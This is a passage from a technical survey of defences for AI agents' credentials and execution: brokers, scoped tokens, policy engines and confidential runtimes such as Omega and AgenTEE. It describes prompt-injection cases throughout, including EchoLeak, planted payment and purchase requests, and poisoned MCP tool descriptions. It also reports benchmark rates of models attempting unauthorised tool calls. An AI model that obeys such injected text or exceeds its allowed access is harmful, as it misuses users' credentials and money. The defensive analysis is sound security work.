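The successful GitHub call served as a positive control, which makes the other results more informative, because a sandbox with no network access would also have leaked nothing. But the researchers chose the probes, ran each one once in their company's own account on the platform, and judged the outcomes, with no outside tester. The results apply to two connectors as Corvic had configured them on one day. A customer's configuration could differ, as the FRED error suggests.

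Kenney and colleagues also did not test the vault against an attacker. They ran no prompt-injection benchmark and did not try redirects or a compromised destination. They did not verify how Corvic encrypts stored keys, separates customers from one another or limits administrators' access, so customers cannot tell from the study whether Corvic's staff could read their keys.

### The confused deputy

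An agent that cannot read a key can still misuse it. The programmer Norm Hardy described this in 1988 as the confused deputy problem. A compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. The directory also held a billing file. A user who had no right to change that file named it as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) formally defines a confused deputy. Let U be the party making a request, D the deputy and p a privilege. D is a confused deputy if p ∉ Priv(U), p ∈ Priv(D), and D exercises p as a consequence of U's request. The definition does not depend on whether D can see the credential, so hiding the credential from D does not remove the problem. In EchoLeak, U was the sender of the email and D was Copilot.

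*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one message contains a payment request. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user's task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can confirm who is calling but cannot detect that a stranger's text prompted the call. A vault would have supplied the credential for this payment just as it would for a legitimate one.

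Common agent software leaves this gap open. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the particular account or amount in a call is allowed. In an accompanying sandboxed test of 27 models, cheaper models attempted an unauthorised call in 60.3% of trials on average, and flagship models in 18.9%. The flagship models varied widely, and Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted no unauthorised calls.

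### Scope, expiry and approval

Limits on the values in each call can stop some of this misuse. CapSeal's schema check would accept an attacker's account number if the schema asked only for text in the right format. Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, instead checks the account against a list the operator wrote and the amount against a ceiling. In a simulated payment service, two older models each attempted a fraudulent payout in all ten of their trials, and ScopeGate refused every one. An early version accepted an amount that was not a number, because the comparison with the ceiling did not catch it. These rules cannot stop a harmful payment under the ceiling to an approved account.

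A token can also carry its own limits. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a broker that issues short-lived, single-task tokens, each tied to the program that receives it. In 2,000 synthetic scenarios, a compromised helper agent could perform all 8,100 available actions with a broad token, compared with an average of 1.5 with a narrow one. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a related product, and they used no live model. The reduction follows almost directly from the design, since each token permits only the assigned task, but it shows how much unneeded authority a broad token grants.

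Token expiry mainly limits the damage from theft. The attackers in Microsoft's report depended on secrets that still worked, and a ten-minute token would probably have expired before they found it. Expiry does much less against a confused deputy, an agent tricked into misusing its own access, because the agent can act on a planted email within seconds of reading it, while its token is still valid. The July 2026 revision of MCP's authorization rules supports short-lived tokens and restricts each one to a single server, which limits replay on other servers but not misuse on that server.

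Human approval can catch a request that fits every rule but that the user never intended. In SUDP, the agent proposes an exact operation, and the user approves it with an authenticator such as a passkey. The approval includes a signature over a hash of the operation, so the agent cannot later change details such as the payee. It also carries a key that the broker needs to decrypt the stored secret, so a thief who copies the broker's storage cannot use the secrets in it. Catching unintended requests still depends on the user reading each one. CapSeal can also require approval, but approval was switched off in the SSH capability that Jin and colleagues print from their tests.

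### The broker inside an enclave

Jin and colleagues exclude from CapSeal's guarantees any attacker with administrator rights on the machine, who could read the key from the broker's memory or replace the broker with another program. The operator of a cloud data centre could do the same.

Running the broker in an enclave would close this gap, and the credential's owner could check the broker's attestation before handing over the key. The broker would still carry out any harmful request that its rules allow. Yu and colleagues make the same distinction for SUDP. They prove six of their seven security properties without special hardware and rely on an enclave only for the seventh, which is that the secret stays confidential even if an attacker can read the broker's memory.

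Neither CapSeal nor the Corvic study tests a broker in an enclave. Jin and colleagues write that they extend CapSeal to enclaves, but their threat model and limitations exclude hardware attestation from the first version. Kenney and colleagues do not describe an enclave in the Corvic study.

Moving CapSeal's broker into an enclave would take some redesign. The broker relies on the operating system to identify the agent, so an operator who still controls that system could pose as the agent and request actions without seeing the key. The agent would need to prove its identity to the broker in some other way, perhaps by running in an attested enclave itself. The broker's record of revoked handles and used quotas would also need protection against rollback.

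## Omega: a confidential cloud runtime for agents

A broker that runs in an enclave still needs a way to recognise the agent calling it, and one option is to put the agent in attested hardware as well. Omega is a research system that does this for many agents at once. A team at the Technical University of Munich published the design in December 2025. Omega places the agents, their language model and a policy engine inside one confidential virtual machine with a confidential GPU attached, so the cloud operator can't read any of them. Users can check what the machine is running before they send it a task.

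Several parties have to rely on such a machine without trusting one another. A user supplies private data, one company writes the agent, another may supply the model, and a cloud company owns the hardware. Rameshan and Messmer (2026) of IBM Research expect a marketplace of independent tools, often from outside vendors, which would add more parties. The Omega team assumes that the operator may be malicious, that other agents on the same machine may be malicious, and that attackers may plant text in what an agent reads.

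### The cost of one machine per agent

Giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine would be simpler, and the hardware would keep the agents apart. But these machines are slow to start, as the Munich group knew from earlier work on serverless computing, in which a cloud company starts a short program on demand and clears it away afterwards. In *Confidential Serverless Computing*, Sabanic, Misono and colleagues (2025) found that a confidential virtual machine took about 8.3 seconds to start, compared with 3.7 seconds for an ordinary one. Part of the extra time is spent generating keys, encrypting memory and measuring what the machine loads. Measuring the operating system's kernel alone took up to 1.1 seconds.

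Confidential machines also used much more memory than lightweight ordinary ones, about 168 GB compared with 8.5 GB for 500 small programs. A server can normally keep one copy of data that several machines share, but not when each machine encrypts its memory with a different key. The test server's hardware also limited it to about 500 confidential machines, however much memory was free. Messages between the machines were slow because the sender has to encrypt each one and copy it through a buffer that the operator can see.

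Omega starts one machine and runs the agents inside it. In the team's tests, Omega started an agent in roughly 0.1 seconds, compared with about 6.5 seconds for an ordinary virtual machine (65.2 times faster) and roughly 18 seconds for a confidential one (181.2 times faster). These figures exclude the one-time start of Omega's own machine. Ordinary containers started 3.3 times faster than Omega, but they share the host's operating system and don't protect their data from it. With many idle agents, Omega used less than a tenth of the memory that separate confidential machines needed, but 1.54 GiB more than containers.

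The team also simulated 64 servers handling about a million requests for 10,000 agents, using request timings from real traffic on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Among the slowest 1% of requests, the wait for an agent to start was about 20 times shorter with Omega than with separate confidential machines, and similar to that with containers. The team assigned requests to agents at random, but real users would probably use some agents more than others.

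### Three levels inside one machine

Software inside an AMD confidential virtual machine can run at four privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3, with 0 the most powerful. The hardware keeps a table that records who owns each page of memory and what each level may do with it. The same table protects the machine from a hypervisor that tampers with memory mappings, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain. Omega's design uses three of the levels:

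- **Level 0** holds the trusted monitor, a small program that sets the permissions of everything below it. It also records the measurements of the software that loads after it, in a software version of the security chip found in many computers.
- **Level 1** holds the platform, which runs on Linux and controls storage, the network and the GPU. On top of the platform sits an orchestrator, written in Python, which starts agents, carries their messages and contains the policy engine.
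- **Level 2** holds the agents. Each runs in a "trustlet", a sandboxed process with its own address space and no direct access to the network or disk.

To send an email, an agent therefore has to make a request to the orchestrator. If a planted document takes control of the agent and even gets it to run hostile code, that code still runs at level 2, where the processor should stop it from reading or changing the policy engine's memory.

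All the agents run at level 2, so the levels don't separate them from one another. Four levels would be too few to give hundreds of agents one each. The platform separates the agents with page tables, which determine what memory each process can access. Users therefore have to trust Linux too. A serious flaw in Linux could expose every agent in the machine, whereas with one machine per agent it would expose one agent at a time. The benchmarks measure the savings from sharing a machine but not this added risk.

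Omega takes the trustlet from the group's earlier system, Hacher. Unlike Omega, Hacher ran Linux at a lower privilege level than the protected programs, so they didn't have to trust it. Sabanic and colleagues counted about 1.1 million lines of trusted code in Hacher, compared with 4.8 million in a normal confidential virtual machine. Omega gives up some of that reduction because its platform is built on Linux.

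The language model runs in its own trustlet, and only this trustlet sends work to the GPU. Before using the GPU, the platform checks its attestation and sets up an encrypted channel to it. Agents pass prompts to the model through shared memory, and the model service processes prompts from several agents together for efficiency. Agents can share one base model and still behave differently because the service can load an adapter for each agent. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that tunes the model for a particular job. The platform also keeps an encrypted log of each application's long-term memory, with a counter to detect rollback.

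Omega gives credentials no special treatment. An agent can make calls for input, the model, tools, other agents and saved state, but none of these calls uses a credential on the agent's behalf. If a developer gives the agent a mailbox token, it is stored in the agent's memory, where the operator can't access it but the model or its code might. A broker like CapSeal would fit well beside the policy engine, which already handles every outgoing tool call.

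### Differential attestation

A user of Omega has more to check than the owner of a single enclave, because a genuine machine may still be running the wrong agent, a cheaper model than the one promised, or altered rules. Measuring all of these again for every request would be slow, so Omega uses differential attestation, which measures each component once, keeps the result in protected memory, and adds only what is new.

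The chain begins when the machine starts. The processor measures the monitor, and the monitor loads the firmware, which loads the platform. The monitor holds the expected measurements of the firmware and the platform, and startup continues only if both match. The platform then obtains the GPU's attestation report.

A new user then goes through much the same exchange as the phone in the mailbox example, except that the processor's report also includes a hash of the GPU's report. This prevents the operator from pairing a genuine machine with a report from some other GPU. At the end, the user and the machine agree on an encryption key for later requests, and the user doesn't have to repeat this step.

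The user can now send a task, together with a policy and a fresh nonce. The first time anyone uses a particular agent, Omega fetches its code, model, adapter and built-in policy from a registry and measures each one. After the agent finishes, Omega measures the input, the user's policy and the result. Let P stand for the platform's measurements and H for the hash function. For request k, the report covers two groups of values:

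- P, H(agent), H(model), H(adapter), H(agent policy)
- H(inputₖ), H(user policyₖ), H(resultₖ), nonceₖ

The values in the first line stay the same until a component changes, so only those in the second line need to be computed for each request. The measured times below are averages over 100 runs.

| Part | Time | When Omega needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | 8.3 s | A user's first contact |
| Model | 15.6 s | First use of the model |
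| Agent | 1.6 s | First use of the agent |
| Input and result | About 0.2 s | Every request |

These steps would take nearly 26 seconds for the first request if done one after another. Later requests could take about 0.2 seconds each if Omega reuses the stored measurements. The model probably takes longest to measure because its many gigabytes of weights must all be hashed.

The final report lets the user tie an answer to a particular model and set of rules. If the provider secretly swapped in a smaller model, the hash would be different. Omega also lists model attestation as its protection against models with hidden backdoors, but attestation can't detect a backdoor that was already in the version the user approved. The user also needs a trustworthy expected value for every item in the first line.

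### What the Tamarin proof covers

The team checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a mathematical model of a protocol and can prove that none exist. The attacker in the model has full control of the network, including the ability to read, change or drop any message, and can also take over participants and learn their secrets. The model sets no limit on the number of participants or simultaneous sessions.

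Tamarin proved two properties. First, if a user completes the platform check and obtains an encryption key, then a genuine Omega machine in the configuration the user checked set up that same key, and the attacker never learns it. Second, if the user accepts the report returned with a result, then a genuine Omega machine computed that result earlier for that request, using the agent, model, data and policy the request called for. The attacker learns neither the request nor the result. The whole analysis took about 200 seconds on a server.

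The proof assumes that the processor's and the GPU's attestation reports are sound, so it doesn't cover an attacker who has extracted a signing key from the hardware. It also assumes a secure, attested connection to the registry that supplies agents and models, and Tamarin treats encryption as unbreakable. The proof doesn't cover availability, because an attacker who can drop every message can always stop the service.

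The proof covers a model of the protocol, not the Python and Linux code that implements it, so a programming error could break a guarantee that holds in the model. The proof also models the platform check and the agent's execution separately, so it doesn't directly cover problems that arise only when the two interact. It establishes secrecy only for the exchange between the user and Omega. If an agent followed instructions in a planted email and forwarded the request to a stranger, that would not violate anything in the model.

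### One purchase through the policy engine

The policy engine is meant to prevent that last kind of leak. Its rules apply to tool calls over MCP and messages to other agents over A2A. They do not restrict the agent's exchanges with the model, on the grounds that a bad plan does no harm until the agent acts on it.

A rule can name the permitted servers and tools, restrict the values in a call, limit how often the agent calls a tool, or require the user's permission. An agent's developer can write a policy with blanks for the user to fill in, such as the list of approved shops. Omega translates the policy into the language of Open Policy Agent, a widely used open-source rule engine, and refuses any call that no rule allows.

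One of the team's examples is a shopping agent. The user asks for a guitar, but text planted by the seller tells the agent that it has to buy two. The policy for this case permits one purchase from an approved shop. In simplified notation:

allow(call) if server ∈ approved shops, and tool = buy_item, and count(buy_item) ≤ 1

The agent's model generates a request to buy a guitar, and the agent's code sends the orchestrator a message naming the shop's server, the buying tool and the item. The policy engine extracts these fields. All three conditions hold: the shop is on the list, the tool is the right one, and the count, including this call, is 1. The orchestrator therefore forwards the message, and the shop confirms the order.

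The model still has the planted text in its context and requests another guitar. The count would now be 2, so the last condition fails and the orchestrator doesn't contact the shop, even if the model still concludes that the user needs two guitars. The orchestrator logs the decision and returns an error to the agent, which can try something else or finish the task.

The count in such a rule has to include the call under review, because a count of completed purchases would stand at 1 when the second request arrived and would let that request through. The printed rule also has a typo in its counting condition, "but_item" instead of "buy_item". As written, the rule would count calls to a tool that doesn't exist, so the count would stay at zero and the agent could buy any number of guitars. The tested version presumably had the right name, since it blocked the repeat purchases. But the syntax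 check that the team describes for its compiler wouldn't catch this error, because a misspelled tool name is valid syntax.

The rule also doesn't control which guitar the agent buys or at what price. If the planted text steered the first purchase to the most expensive guitar in the shop, the rule would still allow the call. Omega's language can express a price ceiling or a list of items, but someone has to think to add it. A user who wants two guitars has to say so in the policy before the agent starts.

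The engine would also probably have missed the EchoLeak attack, in which the data left through Copilot's answer. An Omega agent returns its answer to the user through a separate call, and the policy language has no conditions for that call.

### Attack tests

To test the policy engine, the team adapted MCPSecBench, a set of attacks on agents that use MCP. They wrote new attacks in five categories and a policy to stop each one. The agent could reach three servers with simulated tools. Each category had 20 user requests, and the team ran the set ten times using GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025.

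| Attack | Success without policy | Success with policy | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending private data to a stranger | 99.5% | 0% | Limited the files or recipients |
| Repeating a purchase | 90% | 0% | Limited the number of calls |
| Opening a forbidden file | 100% | 0% | Listed the permitted files |
| Using a privileged tool | 99.5% | 0% | Contained no rule allowing the tool |
| Changing the amount of a transfer | 100% | 0% | Asked the user to confirm |

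The scoring was sound because the team had the simulated tools report whether an attack had worked, based on the values the tools received. The original benchmark asked a language model instead, which the team found unreliable.

The zeros are weaker evidence of security than they seem, because the policies forbade the same tool calls and values that counted as successful attacks. The team knew each attack when they wrote the rule for it. The result is useful because it shows that the engine applied its rules correctly about a thousand times, but it doesn't measure how often a real user's policy would contain the rule needed to stop an unexpected attack. The benchmark review by Hong and colleagues suggests that a general-purpose agent's policy may well lack that rule.

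The attacks didn't adapt to the policies either. A determined attacker would look for harmful actions that the rules permit, such as sending data to an approved recipient who shouldn't see it.

In the money transfer test, the user asked to send $125, the planted text raised the amount, and the policy engine asked the user to approve the call. The 0% therefore depends on the user noticing the wrong amount and refusing. The team marks this figure as relying on confirmation but ran no study with real users. A rule fixing the amount at $125, which Omega's policy language can express, would have blocked the altered transfer without asking the user.

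Attacks often succeeded without a policy, partly because the team put the hostile text directly into the model's context. When Peters-Gill and colleagues delivered attacks through tools, the newest models they tested resisted nearly all of them. A policy engine would have fewer attacks to block with models like these, but it would still provide a limit that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

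### How much useful work survives

The team also counted how often the agent made the correct tool call for the user's task.

| Model | No attack | Attack, no policy | Attack with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

The policy helped every model, apparently because the error message after a refused call gave the model a chance to try again. But the attacks still did damage, and an attacker who can't steal a user's documents may be able to stop the agent from finding them. GPT OSS 120B failed on about one task in five even though every attack had failed, and the smallest model failed on nearly three in four.

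The results have no column for a policy without an attack, so they don't show how often the rules would block legitimate work, the problem that made CaMeL's policies hard to use. Such blocking was probably rare in these tests because the requests and rules were designed to fit each other. It could be much more common in an office where people ask for unforeseen things.

### Speed

Checking a call against the policy took 39.8 milliseconds on average, while the model took about 1.67 seconds to produce the request. The check adds less than 2.5% to that time, which few users would notice.

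The team ran a broader test on WebArena, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on realistic copies of websites, such as a shop or a discussion forum. They used four of its six sites with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and divided the total time for each task by the number of turns the agent took. Omega was 5–20% faster per turn than separate confidential machines. It was 7% slower on average than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers. These figures include the time to start an agent but not the time Omega takes to make measurements for attestation, so Omega would compare much less favourably on a first request. As a task goes on, starting time matters less, and the model and tools account for most of the delay.

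The team attributes the gap between Omega and unprotected systems to the GPU's confidential mode, which the containers and ordinary machines didn't use. Their separate test of the model gives mixed support for this. Throughput fell by less than 3%, but the test ran at only one request per second, a load light enough that it could hide a slower GPU path. The time to the first word of an answer rose from 20.4 milliseconds in containers to 31.3 in Omega, with almost all of the increase in the model's processing.

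Omega improves performance most when agents communicate with each other. Two agents in the same machine can exchange messages through shared memory instead of a network connection, which cut the delay by a factor of three to seven. Chains of agents performed up to 7.4 times better than they did on separate confidential machines. An application that delegates constantly would benefit more than an assistant that mostly waits for a mail server. Shared memory doesn't help either of them communicate with an agent that runs at a different company.

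### What the prototype left out

The prototype was tested on two AMD server processors and an NVIDIA H100, without the three privilege levels or the trusted startup that measures each piece of software as it loads. The attack results are still informative about the rules, since a rule gives the same answer at any privilege level. However, they don't show that the engine enforcing those rules is safe from tampering by hostile code in an agent, because the hardware barrier between the agent and the engine was missing.

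The team estimated that the barrier would add an overhead of 0.005–0.03%. They based this on the time to switch between levels and back, about 0.01 milliseconds, and the number of calls an agent made to Omega during the WebArena tasks. The estimate is likely to be too low because it covers only the agent's deliberate calls to Omega, while a running program also relies on the operating system for memory, interrupts and files. *Cabin* (2024), which describes a working system that confines programs with the same AMD feature and handles these events, reports overheads of about 5% and 10% on two benchmarks. Those benchmarks were computationally demanding, and an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down less. Even with an overhead of a few per cent, Omega would still start much faster and use much less memory than separate machines.

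Omega's threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks on the hardware. Excluding side channels is common in this field, but it matters more for a system that runs many agents on one machine. Different customers' agents would share processor caches, and the model would process their prompts together, so a hostile agent could try timing attacks on the others.

The team left impersonation of tool servers out of the tests for a different reason. They count it among the attacks that Omega prevents by design, because Omega checks the server's attestation. The published results therefore don't show whether that check works.

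Forough and colleagues rate Omega as one of the more complete attempts at a confidential agent runtime. They judge that it directly covers five of their nine security goals, including the integrity of tool calls, and partly covers the other four: memory confidentiality, provenance, freshness and resistance to side channels. They give credit for having a mechanism for a goal, whether or not anyone has tested it. The ratings therefore describe the full design, but the prototype used for the measurements implemented only part of it.

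Omega has not yet appeared at a conference. The Munich group's own list, TUM's *Publications*, includes it only as a 2026 preprint, though the list already has papers for 2027 and shows that Hacher, renamed Wallet, appeared at the NSDI networking conference in 2026. The team promised to release Omega's code and test setup. Omega's entry has a "Code" label, but so does nearly every other entry, so this is weak evidence of a release. Developers who want only the policy engine can instead use *cMCP (Confidential MCP)* (2026), an open-source preview of a gateway that checks MCP calls against written rules and can run in an enclave.

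## AgenTEE: isolating an agent on the user's own device

An agent can also run on the user's own phone or computer, so that no cloud company handles its prompts, saved notes or working memory. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Maheri et al., 2026), presented at a machine learning systems workshop in April, describes a research design that splits such an agent into parts and runs each part in its own confidential virtual machine. The work comes mainly from Imperial College London, and three of its authors also wrote the survey of confidential computing for agents.

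### Who distrusts whom

Several companies may supply parts of one agent. One writes the agent's code and system prompt, another trains the model, and others provide apps for banking or travel, which hold API keys and access tokens. Each company has secrets the others might want. None of them trusts the device's operating system either, because malware could take it over, or the device's owner could use it to copy a model.

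Some of these secrets also affect the user's safety. An attacker who has read an agent's system prompt can tailor a prompt injection to it. The model also keeps a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results from the text it has already processed. An attacker who can alter this cache may be able to steer the model without changing any visible text.

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that users, by contrast, trust their own device, including its ordinary operating system. That system runs the screen and keyboard, so it handles every request before the agent receives it. If malware controls the phone, AgenTEE should still protect the model company's weights, but not the user's message to the dentist, which the malware can read as the user types it.

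Phones already have some hardware protection. Arm's TrustZone suits small jobs such as face recognition, but it has too little memory, and is too closed to outside developers, to run a whole agent. Android can also run virtual machines that its kernel cannot read, but these rely on Android's hypervisor rather than a hardware barrier.

### A separate realm for each part

AgenTEE uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), whose confidential virtual machines are called realms. The hardware tracks which memory pages belong to realms and blocks the ordinary operating system and hypervisor from accessing them. Firmware called the Realm Management Monitor isolates the realms from one another. It has about 27,000 lines of code, while the hypervisor, which the companies no longer have to trust, has about 300,000.

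AgenTEE puts the agent's code, the program that runs the model, and the third-party apps each in a separate realm, so a flaw in a travel app shouldn't expose the model's weights or the bank's token. Omega's agents, by contrast, share one virtual machine.

The parts start up as follows:

1. Each company's software starts in a realm from a publicly available image, which the monitor measures.
2. The realm opens an encrypted connection to the company and presents an attestation signed by the monitor.
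3. If the measurement is the expected one, the company sends its private material, such as the weights, the system prompt or the agent's code.
4. Each company also checks the attestations of the other realms that its own realm will work with. Each attestation contains an identifier for the realm, and the company passes the approved identifiers to its own realm.
5. The realms use these identifiers to set up shared memory. The agent's realm then tells the ordinary operating system that it is ready for requests.

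The realms rely on their owners to check the other realms. Without the identifier in the fourth step, the hypervisor could wait until a company had approved a realm, shut that realm down, and start a hostile one at the same memory address. The monitor gives every new realm a fresh identifier, so the replacement's identifier would not match the approved realm's.

However, the private material arrives after the measurement. A bank can confirm that the agent's realm started from a known public image, but the attestation doesn't cover the code that the agent's owner sent later, unless the image restricts what it will load. The user has even less assurance, because none of these steps includes a check by the user.

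### How the realms exchange messages

Confidential virtual machines normally share no protected memory, so they have to encrypt the messages they exchange. *Confidential, Attestable, and Efficient Inter-CVM Communication with Arm CCA* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) describes CAEC, a system from an overlapping team that lets these machines share protected memory on CCA. CAEC adds about 1,800 lines of code to the monitor and needs no change to CCA hardware.

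One realm creates a shared region out of its own memory, specifies which realm to share it with, and sets whether that realm can write to it or only read it. The other realm must separately request to attach a region of the same size. The monitor connects the two only after both steps are complete. The creator can withdraw access at any time, and the other realm can't pass its access on to a third.

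AgenTEE uses a short Python module to divide each region into several message channels. To query the model, the agent writes its prompt into a channel as plain text, and the model's realm reads it. The operating system can't read or alter the message.

In tests of messages between two realms, CAEC used 25 to 209 times fewer processor cycles than messages encrypted with OpenSSL, a standard encryption library, with the largest reductions for the largest messages. Unencrypted messages through ordinary shared memory were as fast as CAEC, so the whole speedup comes from leaving out the encryption. This speedup would make little difference to the agents in AgenTEE's tests, whose queries took at least a minute and a half, nearly all of it spent running the model.

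Shared memory can also hold a single copy of a model for several realms, so that each doesn't have to load its own. Abdollahi and colleagues measured how much total memory this saved in the CAEC prototype.

| Shared model | Saving with two realms | Saving with three realms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 16.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 21.0% | 28.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.2% | 38.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.3% | 44.4% |

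The 16.6–28.3% range that Forough and colleagues quote for CAEC matches only the two GPT-2 models. If W is the size of the model, o the other memory each realm needs, and n the number of realms, sharing reduces the total from n(W + o) to about W + no, which saves a fraction (n − 1)W / [n(W + o)]. The saving therefore grows with the model's size and the number of realms, as the table shows. The measured savings are somewhat lower than this formula gives. GPT-2 took an average of 13.4 seconds to answer a query with its weights in either private or shared memory.

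Every realm that shares a model this way can read its weights, so this suits public models or companies that already share a licence. A company with secret weights would keep them in one realm and let other realms send prompts to that realm, as AgenTEE does.

### Why AMD's processors rule this out

AMD's confidential virtual machines can't share protected memory in this way. Forough and colleagues attribute this to encryption, since each machine has its own memory key and can't decrypt a page encrypted with another machine's key. The CAEC team adds that AMD's hardware records a single owner for each protected page and checks it whenever a machine accesses the page. This check would block sharing even if the machines had a common key, so AMD would have to change the hardware.

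On Arm, the hardware separates realms from the ordinary system, but firmware separates the realms from each other, and firmware is easier to change. Intel's TDX could probably support the same kind of sharing with changes to its trusted module and an extra encryption key for each shared region, but the CAEC team has not built this.

### What the operating system can still see and refuse

The ordinary operating system and its hypervisor still manage the device. According to Arm's *Protecting AI with Confidential Computing*, the host hypervisor decides which realm runs and how much memory it gets, so a compromised system can stop the agent or refuse to start it. CAEC's shared regions stay secret if this happens, but the user can't use the assistant.

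The hypervisor can also see the location and size of each shared region, because the monitor has to notify it when realms create or join one. It can see when a realm is running and, like a cloud operator, can monitor the agent's network traffic but can't read its contents.

A compromised system can interfere most directly through the screen and keyboard. Even while the agent's realm works correctly, the system could change "move my appointment" to "cancel my appointment" before passing the request on, or show the user a false confirmation afterwards.

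### The 5.15% result

Abdollahi and colleagues tested two simple agents, a chatbot and a travel planner that writes an itinerary from a destination, a budget and a list of interests. They ran each agent with each of two small models, GPT-2 Medium and Llama 3.2 1B. In the baseline, the agent and the model ran as two ordinary processes on the same operating system. They also ran the agent and the model in two ordinary virtual machines. The table gives the median time per query, in seconds, over nine queries.

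| Agent and model | Processes | Virtual machines | AgenTEE | Overhead over processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, GPT-2 Medium | 93.5 | 96.3 | 98.3 | 5.1% |
| Chatbot, Llama 3.2 1B | 277.8 | 284.9 | 289.6 | 4.2% |
| Planner, GPT-2 Medium | 163.8 | 169.0 | 170.8 | 4.2% |
| Planner, Llama 3.2 1B | 462.3 | 473.3 | 485.2 | 4.9% |

Abdollahi and colleagues report an overhead of 4.08% for the last case, but the overhead calculated from their own times is 4.9%, which is still within the stated limit of 5.15%. In three of the four cases, more than half of the slowdown appears in the ordinary virtual machines, before any confidential protection is added.

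The limit applies to the whole query. The model alone ran up to 6.57% slower, in the chatbot test with GPT-2 Medium. The slowdown for the whole query was smaller in that test because the baseline spent about 1.3 seconds per query outside the model, compared with 0.03 seconds in AgenTEE. The researchers don't explain the baseline's delay, and without it the headline figure would have been about 6.6%.

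These tests covered only the exchange between agent and model. They used two realms, with no third-party app in a realm of its own, and didn't measure how long attestation or startup took. Neither agent used a credential or called a remote service. The researchers ran no attacks, so the argument for AgenTEE's security depends on CCA's guarantees and the system's design.

### How far the test board is from a phone

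The tests ran on a Radxa Rock 5B, an inexpensive single-board computer whose processor doesn't support CCA. OpenCCA, an open-source research platform, uses software to imitate the switch between the ordinary system and the realms. The board lacks the hardware check that keeps the operating system out of realm memory, so the realms in these tests had no real protection from the operating system. According to *RealmEye* (2026), OpenCCA is meant for measuring speed and checking that software works, not for running anything securely.

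The missing check could also affect the timings, since real hardware would apply it to memory accesses. The CAEC team also ran its model-sharing test on Arm's official simulator, which includes the check, and found no errors, but that simulator can't measure realistic speeds. Elsewhere, Forough and colleagues cite a 22% overhead for running a model on a device under CCA, so the overhead on a real phone is still uncertain.

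The absolute times are far too long for everyday use. The travel planner took about eight minutes per query with a one-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards. Abdollahi and colleagues expect modern phone processors to be much faster. A planned extension to CCA would also let realms use graphics and AI chips securely.

*AgenTEE* reported that no CCA hardware was on sale, and *RealmEye* repeated this in August 2026. Data centres are closer to having it. Microsoft states that its Cobalt 200 server processor implements CCA, and its *New Azure Cobalt 200 VMs deliver 50% performance improvement* (2026) announced an early preview of virtual machines that run on the processor. For phones, Arm's *C1-Ultra* lists CCA support as a feature of a processor core. A phone maker that uses this core would still have to supply the rest of the system, including the firmware, and let outside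 companies create realms.

### When a local agent calls a remote tool

For the dentist's appointment, a local agent can read the calendar, look up the user's preference for mornings and choose a free slot without sending any of this to a cloud company, so no data centre operator can copy the agent's memory or log the conversation. A local agent in an ordinary app would also provide much of this privacy. Realms add protection for the agent's and apps' data, including credentials, if something else on the phone is compromised.

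When the agent contacts the practice's booking service, the service receives the user's name, the requested time and the token that authorises the change. Its staff can read and keep this information. If the local model is too weak for a task and the agent uses a larger one in the cloud, much of the context may also leave the phone.

The service's reply can also carry a prompt injection. If the booking app keeps its token in its own realm, the token is protected much as it would be with a broker, but an injection could still trick the agent into asking the app to cancel the appointment. AgenTEE has no policy engine to refuse the request.

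Data can also leave the phone through the realms themselves. The model's realm has a network connection to the company that owns it, and it receives every prompt as plain text. Attestation doesn't prevent its code from sending those prompts to the company. *Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with MICA, a successor to CAEC designed for cloud services. MICA lets each realm's owner restrict its channels to other realms and to the host, and the monitor enforces these limits whatever code runs inside. The limits can extend to a connected realm's own connections, and an outside verifier can check the whole group.

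An agent's owner could use MICA to require that the model's realm communicate only with the agent, and that all network traffic pass through a trusted proxy. On the same type of test platform, checking a group of two realms took 246 milliseconds, checking a group of three took 598, and setting up the rules took about 1.5 seconds. MICA doesn't block timing channels, so a hostile realm could still signal information by varying how long its work takes. The proxy can refuse to contact unapproved servers, but an approved booking service still receives whatever the agent sends it.

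## AttestMCP: checking the identity of tool servers

An agent that uses a booking service has to trust the service with the user's data and handle whatever text it returns. Under MCP, the agent's model reads some of the server's text before the agent calls any tool, because each server supplies the descriptions of its own tools. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) analyses the weaknesses this creates and proposes AttestMCP, an extension that lets an agent check who runs a server and whether a message came from it.

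### What an agent receives from a server

The client, the part of the agent's software that handles MCP, asks the server for a list of its tools. In the current specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the values the tool accepts. A dentist's booking server might list one tool that finds free slots and another that moves an appointment. The client typically places these entries in the model's context window with the user's request. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and the chosen values, then adds the result to the context window.

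Whoever runs the server writes its tool descriptions and can put a prompt injection in them, just as someone can in an email. This attack is called tool poisoning. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes how a malicious description can lead a model to take unauthorised actions despite the user's approval checks. A poisoned description can affect the agent even if it never calls that tool, because the model reads every description.

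An entry may also carry annotations, such as a label marking the tool as read-only, and a client might skip the confirmation step because of that label. But a dishonest developer can put the label on a tool that deletes files. The protocol's maintainers acknowledge this in a blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and the specification requires clients to distrust annotations unless they trust the server.

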